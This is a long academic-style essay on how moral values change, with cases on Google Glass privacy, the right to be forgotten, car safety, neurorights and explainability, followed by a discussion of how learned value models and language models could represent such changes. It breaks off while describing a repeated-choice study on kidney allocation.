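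Alternatively, Jane may not have reinterpreted justice at all. If she had always understood it as distribution according to need, she would have taken two slices when she and Bob were equally hungry and three when she was much hungrier. Her conduct would have changed while her standard stayed the same, just as a town with fixed weights makes new choices in new circumstances. Showing that she reinterpreted justice would require evidence of an earlier lunch at which she was hungrier than Bob and still divided the bread equally.

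Richardson's later work on moral innovation describes a process comparable to value adaptation in a whole society. According to the Berkley Center's *Henry Richardson's Presentation to the Moral Innovation Seminar*, it begins with the conscientious input of individuals, moves through convergence, and ends with the acceptance of a new norm. Richardson also asks when such a process is legitimate, whereas van de Poel and Kudina mainly try to explain how it happens.

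Van de Poel and Kudina note that the new interpretation may persist alongside the old one, either because different people hold them or because everyone can draw on both. A family might divide a cake equally but medicine according to need. A survey that required them to choose one definition of justice would misrepresent their views. If one survey mentioned cake and a later one mentioned medicine, researchers might wrongly conclude that the family had changed their minds.

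### Google Glass and the people around the wearer

Google introduced Google Glass in 2013. The glasses had a camera and an online connection, and could overlay digital information on what the wearer saw. Google treated privacy as control over information and promised users control over their technology and data.

This did little for people near a wearer, who could not see whether the camera was recording, had no settings to adjust and were not asked for their consent. They became suspicious of wearers on dates, in cinemas, in gym locker rooms and elsewhere.

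Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek investigated online discussions of the device to find out how people were reinterpreting privacy. Although there was talk of "the end of privacy as we know it", people did not abandon the value. They put several other understandings beside control of information, and these had more to do with relationships:

- **Civil inattention**, the courtesy by which strangers notice each other and then look away. Someone with a camera at eye level may seem to be staring.
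- **Building an identity**, which is harder if people cannot choose how they appear to different audiences.
- **Sharing experiences online**, where one person's memory of an evening may include others who would rather not appear.
- **Remembering and forgetting**, since a recording can preserve a moment that everyone present would otherwise have forgotten.

Van der Weij and colleagues mention that people experienced Glass as an intrusion even when it was not collecting information. For example, someone might feel uncomfortable having dinner with a wearer whose camera was off. This is the best evidence that defining privacy as control of information was too narrow, since there was no information to control in that situation. Van der Weij and colleagues conclude that privacy in such settings also has a spatial component.

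A defender of the older conception could reply that the other diner cannot be sure the camera is off. On this view, Google had the right conception but gave control only to the wearer. A reliable recording light or a lens cover would give bystanders some control too, which would be a respecification. Researchers could test the two explanations by having the wearer visibly cover the lens. If the other diner relaxes, the problem was probably uncertainty about recording, but if the discomfort remains, it has more to do with shared space or attention.

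Online discussions cannot settle this question. Few people owned the device, so many commenters had probably never sat opposite a wearer, and people who discuss gadgets online may not be typical of the public. The discussions show which understandings of privacy people could formulate when the familiar one proved inadequate, but not how widely or how long people held them.

Van de Poel and Kudina classify the case mainly as value dynamism, and as value adaptation to the extent that the new understandings spread to the wider debate about privacy. Some of those understandings may have been less new than they seemed, because Nissenbaum's 2004 account of contextual integrity could already explain why a camera that is acceptable on a beach is unacceptable in a locker room.

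### When a reinterpreted value is still the same value

If people reinterpret a value drastically enough, it may be more accurate to say that a new value has emerged under an old name. Where to draw the line depends on what makes a value the same value over time.

Pragmatists would naturally identify a value by its function. Van de Poel and Kudina think values help people notice what is morally at stake, evaluate it, find a course of action and justify their choice. On this view, privacy remains the same value as long as it helps people do this for the same sort of problem, such as unwelcome access to their lives. This fits the Glass case well, but different values can have the same function. A code of honour backed by duels and the rule of law backed by courts both deter people from wronging each other and determine what happens if they do. A country that gave up duelling for lawsuits replaced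 one value with another rather than reinterpreting honour. A defender of the functional view could describe honour's function more narrowly, but a description narrow enough to exclude the law might also exclude later forms of honour.

Another method is to compare the cases to which people apply the value. Researchers could make one list of everything people regarded as a violation before the change and another of everything they regarded as a violation afterward, then divide the number of cases on both lists by the number on at least one. A high result would suggest that the value is the same. However, a value can come to cover many more cases without becoming a different one. Suppose supporters of political equality once condemned 5 out of 100 ways of excluding people from voting, and now condemn those 5 and 90 more. The overlap is only 5/95, or about 5%, yet they could plausibly say that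 they had applied the same value more consistently, as the father in Dworkin's example would.

Gradual changes in how a value is specified can hide a large total change. If each generation keeps nine tenths of the cases it inherits and replaces the rest, neighbouring generations will seem to share a value, but after twenty generations only about 12% of the original cases will remain.

A third answer is that a value stays the same as long as people carry on the same dispute about it. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, which he called essentially contested, involve endless disputes about their proper use. He thought rival users could still share a concept if their uses descended from a common exemplar. On this view, people who reinterpret a value have to treat earlier examples and arguments as relevant to their own position. This allows a value to stay the same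 through both the expansion of political equality and slow change over many generations.

But a continuous dispute over what a value means can end by reversing the value. A government might begin by defending freedom of the press, then defend "responsible" freedom, then readers' freedom from false news, and finally require every newspaper to have a licence to publish. Its officials could answer their critics at every stage and keep using the word "freedom", but it would still be strange to call the licensing system a new interpretation of press freedom.

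Continuity of the dispute seems the best starting point, because it explains how a value can change a great deal and still be the same value. The example of the press suggests also checking a few central cases that people on all sides would once have used to explain the value to a child. For press freedom, one such case is a newspaper's right to criticise the government without permission. Once people reject that right, they are talking about a different value.

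By this standard, privacy remained the same value after Google Glass, because the new understandings give no reason to accept secret filming in a locker room. Animal welfare also remained the same value across the two directives, because needless suffering still counted against a way of keeping hens. The standard is less decisive for the right to be forgotten, because people can disagree about which older cases were central.

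Whether a change counts as a new value or a new specification of an old one matters more for some purposes than for others. Historians who want to date the emergence of a value have to decide whether an earlier version already counts. The designers of a camera worn on the face often don't need to decide whether bystanders' concern is an old value or a new one, because bystanders would want to know when the camera is recording either way.

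## Cases that fit more than one kind

People who agree on all the facts of a change in values may still disagree about which kind of change it was. Some of these disagreements end once someone specifies which earlier value is supposed to have changed. Others depend on how broadly people name a value, and in at least one current case the choice of name has legal consequences.

### The right to be forgotten

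The right to be forgotten is a person's claim to have old material about them removed from the internet. According to van de Poel and Kudina, the internet began with the value of remembering and storing everything, which later harmed some people. A teacher could lose a job over an old Facebook photo with alcohol bottles. People who had long since served a sentence could not find work because the conviction was the first thing an employer saw online. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Google in a dispute with Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard who objected to links to 1998 newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property to recover debts.

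Van de Poel and Kudina classify the change as value adaptation, a reinterpretation that carries over to many situations. But they grant that one could also call it emergence, or even value dynamism, a reinterpretation that stays within one situation. They support the last reading by citing the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, a British law that allows people to disregard some convictions after a rehabilitation period. Courts had also had to weigh celebrities' privacy against the public's interest in being informed. On this reading, the internet only required a new balance between values that people already had.

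Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of a starting point:

| Earlier value | What changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping everything online | People adopted a nearly opposite standard | Emergence |
| Privacy | It came to include some control over how long strangers can easily find information | Reconceptualisation |
| A second chance for offenders | People applied it to search results, and to conduct that was never a crime | Change of relevance |
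| Privacy and public information | Privacy gained weight | Reweighting |

Forgetting could plausibly count as a new value only for the culture of the early internet, whose developers may have seen no value in it. British legislators already valued it in 1974.

The case may also involve no change in values. Before search engines, the notices about Costeja González's property would have been in a newspaper archive. The few people who looked for them probably had a reason, such as deciding whether to lend him money. A search engine shows them to anyone who types in his name, even idly. Someone whose weights for privacy and public information never changed could therefore accept the archive and object to the link. The ruling fits this reading quite well, because the court relied on a 1995 data protection directive, and the duty it found applied to Google's links and not to the newspaper's own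 pages.

Adaptation still seems the best label for the wider change. The 1974 law would not have helped the teacher, who had committed no crime, or Costeja González, who had owed money. A standard that covers photos, debts and convictions is more general than any of the older rules, though people could build it from privacy and the idea of a fresh start.

### Car safety and the level of description

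Van der Weij and colleagues present car designers' growing attention to pedestrians and cyclists as a change in priority. They add that, at a higher level of abstraction, it could also be a respecification of "safety" to include the safety of bystanders.

Both descriptions can fit the same judgements exactly. Suppose that people score cars from 0 to 1 for the safety of occupants (o), the safety of pedestrians (p) and economy (e), and that their weights change as follows:

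Before: U = 0.6o + 0.1p + 0.3e

After: U = 0.4o + 0.3p + 0.3e

This is a reweighting. Now suppose that they regard safety as a single value, s, and always give it a weight of 0.7:

U = 0.7s + 0.3e

If people first understand s as (6o + p)/7 and later as (4o + 3p)/7, every car gets the same overall score as in the first description, both before and after the change. But in this description, people have respecified safety without changing any weights. Nobody could tell the two descriptions apart by asking people which cars they prefer.

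Some facts do not depend on whether we treat safety as one value or two, such as whether the people inside the car gave up some protection or only some money. Suppose the extra weight for pedestrians had come from economy instead, so that the later formula was U = 0.6o + 0.3p + 0.1e. The weight of safety as a whole would then have risen from 0.7 to 0.9, and anyone who treated safety as a single value would have to report a reweighting as well as a change in what safety includes.

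People's categories can make one level more natural than the other. If a testing organisation publishes separate ratings for occupants and pedestrians, buyers will tend to think of two values they can trade against each other. If it publishes one safety rating and changes the formula, buyers are more likely to think it has revised what "safe" means.

### Three practical tests

The vocabulary test is whether someone could have stated the complaint before the change, in words that people already used to judge other things. If so, the complaint probably does not require a new value. A man with an old conviction could have told an employer in 1980 that he had served his sentence and deserved a fresh start. The test is too easy to pass if it allows words as broad as "wrong" or "harmful", which suit almost any complaint. A stricter version also requires that listeners at the time would have known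 what would put the matter right. The man's listeners would have known that the employer could disregard the conviction.

Under the adherents test, a change is probably a respecification if people who held the old value would accept the new demand as one of their own. An engineer who designed seat belts in the 1960s would presumably agree that a car is safer if it kills fewer pedestrians, even without ever having thought of pedestrians as part of the job. By contrast, a developer who wanted the internet to preserve everything would see deletion as a loss. Adherents may disagree, however, and those of earlier generations can no longer answer, so researchers have to infer their answers from how they decided similar cases.

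The weights test asks whether any change of weights alone could produce the new judgements, and it has a partly mathematical answer. In the additive model, the difference between the scores of options A and B is

U(A) − U(B) = Σ wᵢ(uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B)).

If A does at least as well as B on every old value, no set of non-negative weights can give B a higher weighted total than A. So if people come to prefer B without changing their judgments of how well each option does on those values, reweighting cannot explain the change.

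Whether a new weight can explain a change in preference depends on which values were already on the list. Suppose that cars A and B are equally safe for their occupants and equally cheap to run, but B has a softer bonnet that injures pedestrians less. If people used to judge cars only by occupants' safety and economy, the two cars tie under any weights, so a new preference for B must come from something other than a change in weights. But if pedestrians' safety was already on the list with a weight of zero, raising that weight is enough to explain the preference.

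Another limit of the weights test is that it can rule out reweighting but not confirm it. Even if new weights could have produced the new judgements, the actual cause may have been a respecification, as with the two descriptions of car safety, or a change in people's circumstances.

### Mental privacy and neurorights

Neurotechnology is any device or method that records or influences the nervous system. It ranges from brain implants for people with Parkinson's disease to headbands, sold for meditation or gaming, that measure the brain's electrical activity. Radu (2025) reports in *Cognitive frontiers* that proposals for "neurorights" to protect the brain and mind have surged since 2017.

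Ienca and Andorno proposed four of them, which *Consent in flux* summarises:

- **Cognitive liberty** protects free and competent decisions about one's own neural activity.
- **Mental privacy** protects against access to neural data without consent.
- **Mental integrity** protects against alterations to mental states without consent.
- **Psychological continuity** protects against disruptions to a person's sense of self over time.

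Bublitz replies that the concerns are genuine but existing rights can deal with many of them. *Chile’s 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* describes a similar view as dominant in the literature. On this view, existing rights, such as those to privacy, autonomy and freedom of thought, cover most situations that neurotechnology is likely to create. Those who disagree think these rights may prove insufficient and want additional protection.

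The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Ienca and Andorno start from established human rights and make them more specific, which sounds more like respecification than emergence. According to *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, scholars generally agree about which interests deserve protection but disagree about how the law should protect them. Some would recognise new rights, some would reshape existing ones, and others would let the interpretation of existing rights evolve. The advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council leans towards the last option. Radu reports that the Council of Europe and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee also favour adapting existing rights.

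A new right does not have to express a new value. *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* distinguishes neurorights as moral claims from neurorights as legal instruments, which have to fit with other rights and institutions. A parliament might create a right to mental privacy because judges were applying the old privacy law too timidly, even though no one's understanding of privacy had changed. Conversely, judges might protect a new value by interpreting an old right more broadly.

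The practical tests give different results for different neurorights. Suppose an employer uses a headband to find out when a worker is bored. The worker needs no new vocabulary to complain that her thoughts are none of the employer's business, and anyone who already objected to employers reading private letters would probably take her side. Mental privacy therefore looks like a respecification of privacy that people hardly needed until someone could measure what went on in their heads.

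Psychological continuity is a better candidate for a new value. *Consent in flux* reports an argument by Cassinadri and Ienca that removing a brain implant against a patient's will can take away part of the person as well as a tool. The patient could object to the operation on grounds of bodily integrity. But if the manufacturer switched the implant off remotely, nobody would touch her body, and a complaint about a broken contract would not cover much of what she had lost. People already have words for such a loss, since they have long said that relatives with dementia are no longer themselves. But they have mostly used those words to describe a misfortune rather than a wrong that someone committed.

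Chile adopted the new label in 2021, when it amended its constitution to protect "cerebral activity and its data", as Radu quotes it. In August 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete all the brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator. Radu treats the ruling as a landmark for neurorights. But Girardi may not have needed the amendment, because a court might have ordered the deletion under an ordinary right to privacy.

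Laws written under a new label can also protect people less than laws written under the old one. Radu cites Magee and colleagues, who found that most laws on mental privacy cover only information taken directly from the nervous system. They often leave out eye movements and variations in heart rate, from which companies can also infer mental states. Legislators who started from the older value of privacy would have little reason to exclude this information, since it makes no difference to the bored worker whether her boredom is detected from her brain activity or her pulse.

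In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which UN News (2025) describes as non-binding guidance for national policies. The foreword to *Ethical Issues of Neurotechnology*, an earlier report by UNESCO's bioethics committee, had raised the question of whether existing human rights were adequate or people needed new, neuro-specific ones. *UNESCO Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (Feinholz, 2026) lists the draft's seven values and nine principles. None of the headings mentions neurorights or mental privacy. The closest are "Autonomy and Freedom of Thought" and a principle on protecting neural data and other data that allow inferences about mental states.

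Accounts of the adopted version also emphasise existing rights. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* describes the recommendation's values as largely in line with existing human rights principles. Three national commissions for UNESCO say in a brochure that it builds on the UN Charter and international human rights law. But many of the requirements are new and detailed. For instance, workers must opt in before an employer uses neurotechnology on them, and be able to opt out at any time. Under the recommendation, countries should also prohibit using neurotechnology to market to people while they sleep. It also covers heart-rate and eye-tracking data from which someone could infer mental states.

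One would expect a respecification to add new requirements under old rights. But the recommendation is only modest evidence about people's values. Diplomats from 194 countries can agree more easily on wording based on treaties that many of them have already accepted, so they would have reason to use it even if the concern behind it were new.

### Explainability

In a summary of his paper with Kudina, van de Poel gives explainability as an example of a new value that arose because machine learning is opaque, although he later calls it only "(somewhat) new". The European initiative AI4People treated explainability as an addition to older principles. Boenink and Kudina (2020), in *Values in responsible research and innovation*, describe how in 2018 the initiative took four familiar principles of biomedical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and added "explicability"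 as a fifth. Its reason was that at best only the most expert observers can see or understand how AI works.

When a bank refuses someone a loan and will not say why, the applicant can accuse it of secrecy, as people have long accused officials. But this accusation assumes that someone at the bank knows the reason. If a large neural network made the decision, the staff may not know either, and the applicant still wouldn't know the reason if the bank published the whole program, including every number in it.

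The weights test rules out a change in weights as the explanation. Suppose people used to understand transparency as disclosure, and a bank can choose between two systems that are equally accurate, equally fair and fully published. Only one is simple enough for applicants to follow. The two systems tie on all the old values, so giving disclosure more weight could not lead anyone to prefer the simple one. People who prefer it must be using a different standard, or a different understanding of the old one.

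Explainability is probably a different understanding of an old value. Courts in many countries have to give reasons for their judgments, partly so that the losing side can appeal. A scan of the judge's brain would hardly satisfy supporters of that rule, because they wanted reasons that the people affected could understand and challenge. People who value explainability want the same from a machine. On this reading, they have respecified accountability to cover decisions that no human made.

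Explainability could still become a value of its own if people applied it more generally. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, and many patients accept this as long as trials have shown that the drugs help. If patients who were used to demanding explanations from software started to demand them for drugs too, the standard would no longer be limited to one technology. For now it resembles a proto-value, since people apply it mainly to the kind of situation in which it arose.

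### The objection that values are practices

A sceptic could say that these cases are hard to classify because there is nothing definite to classify. Boenink and Kudina provide much of the material for this objection. They examined the literature on responsible innovation, which tries to align new technology with society's values, and found that most authors treated values as ready-made things to be looked up in a treaty or learned by asking people. Boenink and Kudina call this the "entity trap" and think language encourages it, because a noun like "privacy" seems to name a thing.

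On one view, values are the changing results of valuing, which people do largely out of habit. For example, someone may drive to work every day without deciding each morning that comfort matters more than sustainability. The habit may have started because there was no public transport between home and work.

A sceptic could turn this into an argument against the whole classification:

1. People have access to values only through practice, as they judge and act in particular situations.
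2. A word like "privacy" is shorthand for the results of many such judgements.
3. Each new situation can change what the word covers, so values have no fixed boundaries.
4. To distinguish a new value from a new specification of an old one, researchers have to know where the old value ended. To identify a reweighting, they have to know that the values themselves stayed the same.
5. Therefore no fact settles which kind of change occurred.

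Boenink and Kudina accept something close to the first three steps. They also support part of the fourth, because they criticise the idea that people settle a conflict between privacy and safety only by ranking or balancing them. People may instead reinterpret one of the two values, and then the weights before and after are not weights of the same things. But Boenink and Kudina do not draw the sceptic's conclusion. They remain agnostic about whether values exist independently of people, and Kudina later co-wrote the paper that distinguishes dynamism, adaptation and emergence.

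Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, draw on research on co-production, which holds that technology and society shape each other. They argue that people choose among an almost infinite number of descriptions of an AI system. For example, many Israelis see the Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system, as defending lives, while others may see it as a tool of hegemony. Johnson and Verdicchio are writing about the values people attribute to technology, but a sceptic could make the same argument about descriptions of value change.

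In one of their own examples, they write that respect for persons had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when people began to interpret it as requiring doctors to get patients' informed consent before experimenting on them. Yet the Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, already made voluntary consent essential. Someone who describes the code as an early form of respect for persons will date the change a generation earlier than someone who describes it as a separate rule for researchers.

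The objection's last step is its weakest, because vague boundaries do not imply that there are no facts. Nobody can say how many people live in London without first choosing a boundary, but once they have chosen one, some answers are wrong. Similarly, whether people reweighted or respecified car safety depends on whether the list of values contains one kind of safety or two. Once researchers have fixed the list and the dates, evidence can count against their classification. In the example with numbers, the weights changed on the longer list but not on the shorter one, and these two descriptions do not contradict each other.

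The level still needs some justification. If well-being is the only value on the list, no new value will ever emerge, because people can describe sustainability, privacy and everything else as part of it. New values would emerge every week if every rule for every device counted as one. A sensible default is the level at which people argued before the change, since it does not rely on distinctions they drew only afterwards. Researchers may depart from it for a particular purpose. For example, an engineer designing a car bonnet has to consider the safety of occupants and pedestrians separately, while a minister dividing a budget between roads and schools may need only one figure for safety.

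The objection has more force against some research methods. Suppose the average weight of privacy rises from 0.3 to 0.5 between two surveys. If respondents were thinking of curtains in the first survey and phone data in the second, the figures measure different things, and the difference between them is not a reweighting. Boenink and Kudina distrust surveys of values for a similar reason and recommend studying what people do, though they admit that such studies are slow and usually cover only a few cases. A quicker precaution is to ask about the same concrete situations in both surveys, such as whether an employer may read a worker's messages.

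Boenink and Kudina also concede that people can hardly do without nouns for values, and they recommend combining the study of practices with consultation and lists of values. Their position allows researchers to use a classification as a tool, as long as they state the level at which they apply it.

Stating the level does not always resolve a practical dispute. A company that sells headbands may prefer to call brain recordings another kind of personal data, while a campaigner may prefer to call the mind a new domain that needs its own protection. A historian can report both descriptions, but a judge may have to choose between them, because a law on personal data may also cover the worker's pulse, while a law protecting the mind may cover only her brain recordings.

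## What a learned value model can express and what data can show

When people start to choose differently, developers of a learned value model have to decide which part of the model to change, and the choices alone may not show which part is wrong. A judge deciding between two descriptions of a change faces much the same problem.

The simplest such model has a list of values and, for each value, a weight and a rule that scores how well an option does on it. The additive model multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. Emergence adds a value to the list, reweighting changes the weights, and respecification changes a scoring rule. Reconceptualisation also changes a scoring rule, but for many kinds of options at once.

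A scoring rule for health can count a wind turbine's noise only if someone has recorded how loud the turbine is. The change of relevance in the wind turbine case may have altered only these recorded facts. Developers therefore have to choose both which values to list and which features of the options to record, and either choice can make a model too narrow.

### Preferences and the properties that matter to a person

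Economists usually treat a person's basic preferences as fixed. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, propose instead that people form preferences by focusing on certain "motivationally salient" properties of the options. A person's preferences change when different properties become salient, but their ranking of combinations of properties stays the same. For example, someone who has had gallstones may start to choose food by whether it is healthy and lose interest in whether it tastes rich.

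The main example is a choice of cakes. One person ranks the combination "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy" alone, then "sweet" alone, then neither. If both properties are salient to her, she prefers a healthy, unsweet cake to a sweet, unhealthy one. If only sweetness is salient, she prefers the sweet one, although her ranking of the combinations hasn't changed.

Such a change can reverse whether people cooperate. Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each player prefers a larger total of the payoffs that are salient to her. If only her own payoff is salient, she does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. If both players' payoffs are salient, she cooperates, because cooperating raises the total from 3 to 4 when the other player cooperates and from 2 to 3 when the other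 defects.

This is similar to adding a value to a list. An earlier paper, *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2009), comes even closer by representing options as points in a space with many dimensions, only some of which matter to the person. But a person in the cake example already has a ranking that covers properties she is not yet considering, so a property that becomes salient to her is more like an existing value becoming relevant than a value nobody held before.

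The framework also cannot represent reweighting, because it fixes the ranking of combinations of properties. Suppose the person who used to choose the healthy cake now chooses the sweet, unhealthy one. On Dietrich and List's account, health must have stopped being salient, so she should no longer care which of two equally sweet cakes is healthier. If she still picks the healthier one, health still matters to her but has lost weight relative to sweetness.

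Dietrich and List consider the objection that their theory could explain any behaviour, since the salient properties can vary. They reply that it makes testable predictions once researchers limit which properties can be salient. For instance, if at most three yes-or-no properties can matter to someone at once, she can sort options into at most eight ranks.

People may switch back and forth between preferences as their situation changes. For example, a man trying to give up alcohol may stay out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside, even if he would learn nothing new about wine there. Researchers who observe people more than once can look for such reversals. Because learning is hard to reverse, reversals would be evidence against the view that preferences stay fixed and people only learn new facts about the options.

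### A gas plant and a wind farm

Suppose a town council that values affordability and reliability has to choose between a gas plant and a wind farm. Its engineers score each option from 0 to 1. The last two columns show scores the council might use later.

| | Affordability | Reliability | Sustainability | Affordability, counting climate damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plant | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
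| Wind farm | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

At first the council uses only the first two columns. Gas scores higher on both, so it wins under any weights. A few years later, the council chooses wind over gas, with the same two plants at the same prices. No change in the two weights could explain this, but at least two other changes could.

The council may have adopted sustainability as a value. If it gives affordability and reliability a weight of 0.25 each and sustainability 0.5, wind scores 0.75 and gas 0.475. If the two older values share the remaining weight equally, wind scores higher than gas whenever sustainability's weight is above about 0.24.

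Alternatively, the council may still have the same two values but now count climate damage as a cost, which lowers gas's affordability score from 0.8 to 0.2. With equal weights, wind then scores 0.60 and gas 0.55. This explanation works only if affordability has a weight of at least about 0.43, because gas is still more reliable.

Researchers could test the two explanations by offering the council two wind farms that cost the same, are equally reliable and prevent the same emissions. One of them would destroy a wetland, a loss that nobody has priced. If the council has only added climate damage to its costs, it should rank the two farms equally. If it has adopted sustainability as a separate value that covers habitats, it should prefer the farm that spares the wetland.

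Even that preference would not be conclusive, because the council might have stretched "affordability" to cover every loss to future residents. The adherents test can help here. A treasurer who had always cared about affordability would probably accept flood damage as a cost, but might not see how losing a wetland made a wind farm less affordable.

The classification also depends on which values the developers listed, as with pedestrians' safety in the car example. If they had listed sustainability from the start with a weight of zero, the first explanation would describe a reweighting.

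Developers might therefore try to list in advance everything that people could come to value. *D2VBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle everyday conflicts between values, draws on Maslow, Rokeach, Scheler and Schwartz to define 158 value concepts, ranging from health to harmony. Such a long list turns some cases of emergence into reweighting. But it helps only if it includes the value that later matters, a rule for scoring options on that value, and the facts that the rule needs.

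### What different kinds of models can express

The simplest value models describe each option by a fixed vector of numbers, such as price and hours of power cuts, and fit a weight to each number. They can express new weights but not new values or new specifications. If the weights can be negative, such a model may still predict the choices that follow those other changes, but with absurd weights. For example, with a weight of 1 for affordability and −1 for reliability, gas scores −0.1 and wind scores 0. The model then correctly predicts that the council will choose wind, but its weights imply that the council likes power cuts.

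Other researchers have models learn the scoring rules too. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learn a scoring rule for each value, then infer the weights from a person's overall choices. Judgements about single values make it possible to distinguish respecification from reweighting. If people change their minds about which of two unchanged journeys is safer, their rule for safety has changed. If they still judge the same journey safer but switch their choice, their weights have probably changed, provided that no value is missing from the list.

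However, rankings on each value do not fully determine the scores. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) shows this with three options and two values. Option A is best on the first value and worst on the second, B is the reverse, and C is in the middle on both. A person prefers A to B and B to C. Suppose A scores 1 on the first value and 0 on the second, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.3 on both. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 then give A, B and C totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which fit the person's preferences.

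Suppose C scores 0.3 and 0.7 instead. The rankings on each value stay the same, but no weights fit her preferences, because she can prefer A to B only if the first value has more weight, and B to C only if the second does. Developers who had fixed these scores first might conclude that she was inconsistent or that a value was missing, when they only needed to adjust the scores. The researchers therefore fit the scores and weights together, giving priority to the rankings on each value.

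They tested the method on the choices of 388 Swiss train travellers, who each chose between two routes nine times. The data included each route's travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains). The researchers assumed that three values guided the travellers: saving time, saving money, and comfort. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway, and left the comparison to the model when only one of the two was better.

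When the researchers treated all the travellers as one group, the model gave comfort a weight of 0.99 and the other two values almost none. It reproduced about 81% of the average traveller's choices, and its scores for each value agreed with every judgement the researchers supplied. They suspect the lopsided weights arose because they had supplied no judgement about comfort in 28% of cases. The scoring rule for comfort could use all four recorded features, so the comfort score may partly reflect what the travellers thought about time and money. A model can therefore predict choices fairly well and pass every check on its scoring rules, even when its weights should not be taken literally.

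The results made more sense with three groups, which raised the figure to 84.5%. About 262 travellers put comfort first, 88 put time first and 38 put cost first. Business trips made up 23% of the group that put time first, against 9% overall, and shopping trips made up 16% of the group that put cost first, against 8% overall. The model had not used trip purpose in training, so these differences are some evidence that the weights reflect real priorities. Still, the researchers judged comfort by their own definition and did not ask the travellers what comfort meant to them. A traveller who chose routes for the scenery would also have been assigned to one of the three groups.

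In their later work with simulated people, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask each person which option does better on each value and which they prefer overall. They assume that people in a society nearly agree about what the values mean, so all groups share the same scoring rules. They use "coherence" to measure how well these rules match individual judgements. In the car simulation, coherence was about 0.89 for achievement and 0.88 for safety, but only 0.75 for comfort. If part of a real society began to understand safety differently, a single shared rule would fit everyone's judgements less well. Developers who kept asking about each value could treat a fall in coherence as a warning of such a change.

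Some researchers build value models by hand that people can edit. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2023), Osman and d'Inverno propose one that draws on social psychology. The first version, *A computational framework of human values for ethical AI* (2023), describes values as taxonomies in which general concepts branch into more specific ones, ending in properties that a program can check. In a community whose members help each other, for example, fairness might mean asking for no more help than one has volunteered. Osman explains that these properties determine how to interpret and assess a value, and that a taxonomy can also record each value's importance. Editors can therefore add values, change their importance or replace properties.

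Someone has to notice that an edit is needed, though. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) warn in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that a concrete definition that works today can become outdated. But programs need such definitions, because abstract values can support opposite conclusions. Concern for the community, for example, may lead some people to defend a polluting factory for its jobs and others to condemn it for its pollution. Noriega and Plaza would involve stakeholders throughout the design cycle, which they extend until the system goes out of service, so people would at least have a chance to propose changes.

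Tzeng and Dignum contrast explicit models with implicit ones, which rely on patterns in data without representing values. An ordinary reward model is implicit. After retraining on the council's new choices, it may well score wind higher, but a single score does not show whether the council acquired a value or redefined a cost.

| Kind of model | Can the list change? | Can the weights change? | Can the scoring rules change? |
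|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector with fitted weights | No | Yes | No |
| Scoring rules and weights learned separately | No | Yes | Yes, using the recorded features |
| Editable taxonomy | Yes, by hand | Yes | Yes, by hand |
| Ordinary reward model | No separate list | No separate weights | Only the overall score changes |
| Language model with written principles | Yes, in words | Roughly | Yes, in words |

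### Whether a language model already has a word for every new value

Developers can give a language model principles in ordinary language, as Anthropic did with the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. They can respond to a change in values by adding a principle, changing which one takes priority, or explaining what a principle requires in a new situation.

Words determine weights only roughly. "Put safety first" does not specify how much more a town should pay for a slightly safer power station. Words can also leave the scoring rule unspecified. If a principle tells a model to be fair without defining fairness, the model must rely on how people used the word in its training data. If people later use the word differently, readers may interpret the principle differently from the model.

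A language model's vocabulary is much larger than any psychologist's list of values. *Values in the Wild* (2025) identified 3,307 distinct values that Claude expressed in real conversations and 2,483 that people expressed. Every value on Schwartz's and Rokeach's lists seemed to have an equivalent among Claude's, which also included values that few established lists contain, such as "logical coherence". Some of the labels probably overlap, but the study suggests that a list drawn up in advance can leave out many values.

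One could go further and argue that a language model already contains every value that might emerge, because new values are usually defined in old words. For example, a well-read person in 1900 would have understood every word in the Brundtland commission's definition of sustainable development. On this view, any value that emerges in a language model was already there with a weight of zero, and only its weight has changed.

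But people can state a standard without valuing it. They can state many that nobody will ever adopt, such as that every town should have an even number of bridges. Developers could not tell from a list of every possible standard which ones people were about to care about. The reader in 1900 also might not have known how to apply the commission's definition to a coal mine, since that requires facts about climate and a view of what later generations will need.

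Researchers could test this by training a language model only on texts written before 1960. They could give one copy the commission's definition and ask it to compare power stations, then ask another copy to compare the same stations without the definition. The first copy might well do a reasonable job. If the second never mentioned later generations, the model would be able to express the new value but could not be relied on to apply it unless told to.

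### What happened when people chose between kidney patients again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how stable people's moral choices are and how instability affects models trained on them. They asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney when only one was available. Each description contained the same eight features:

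- number of dependent children
- years of life the patient would gain
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- obesity level
- hours per week the patient could work after the transplant
- years on the waiting list
- chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney

The researchers invited people to five sessions, about two days apart on average. They analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and six pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and patients to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

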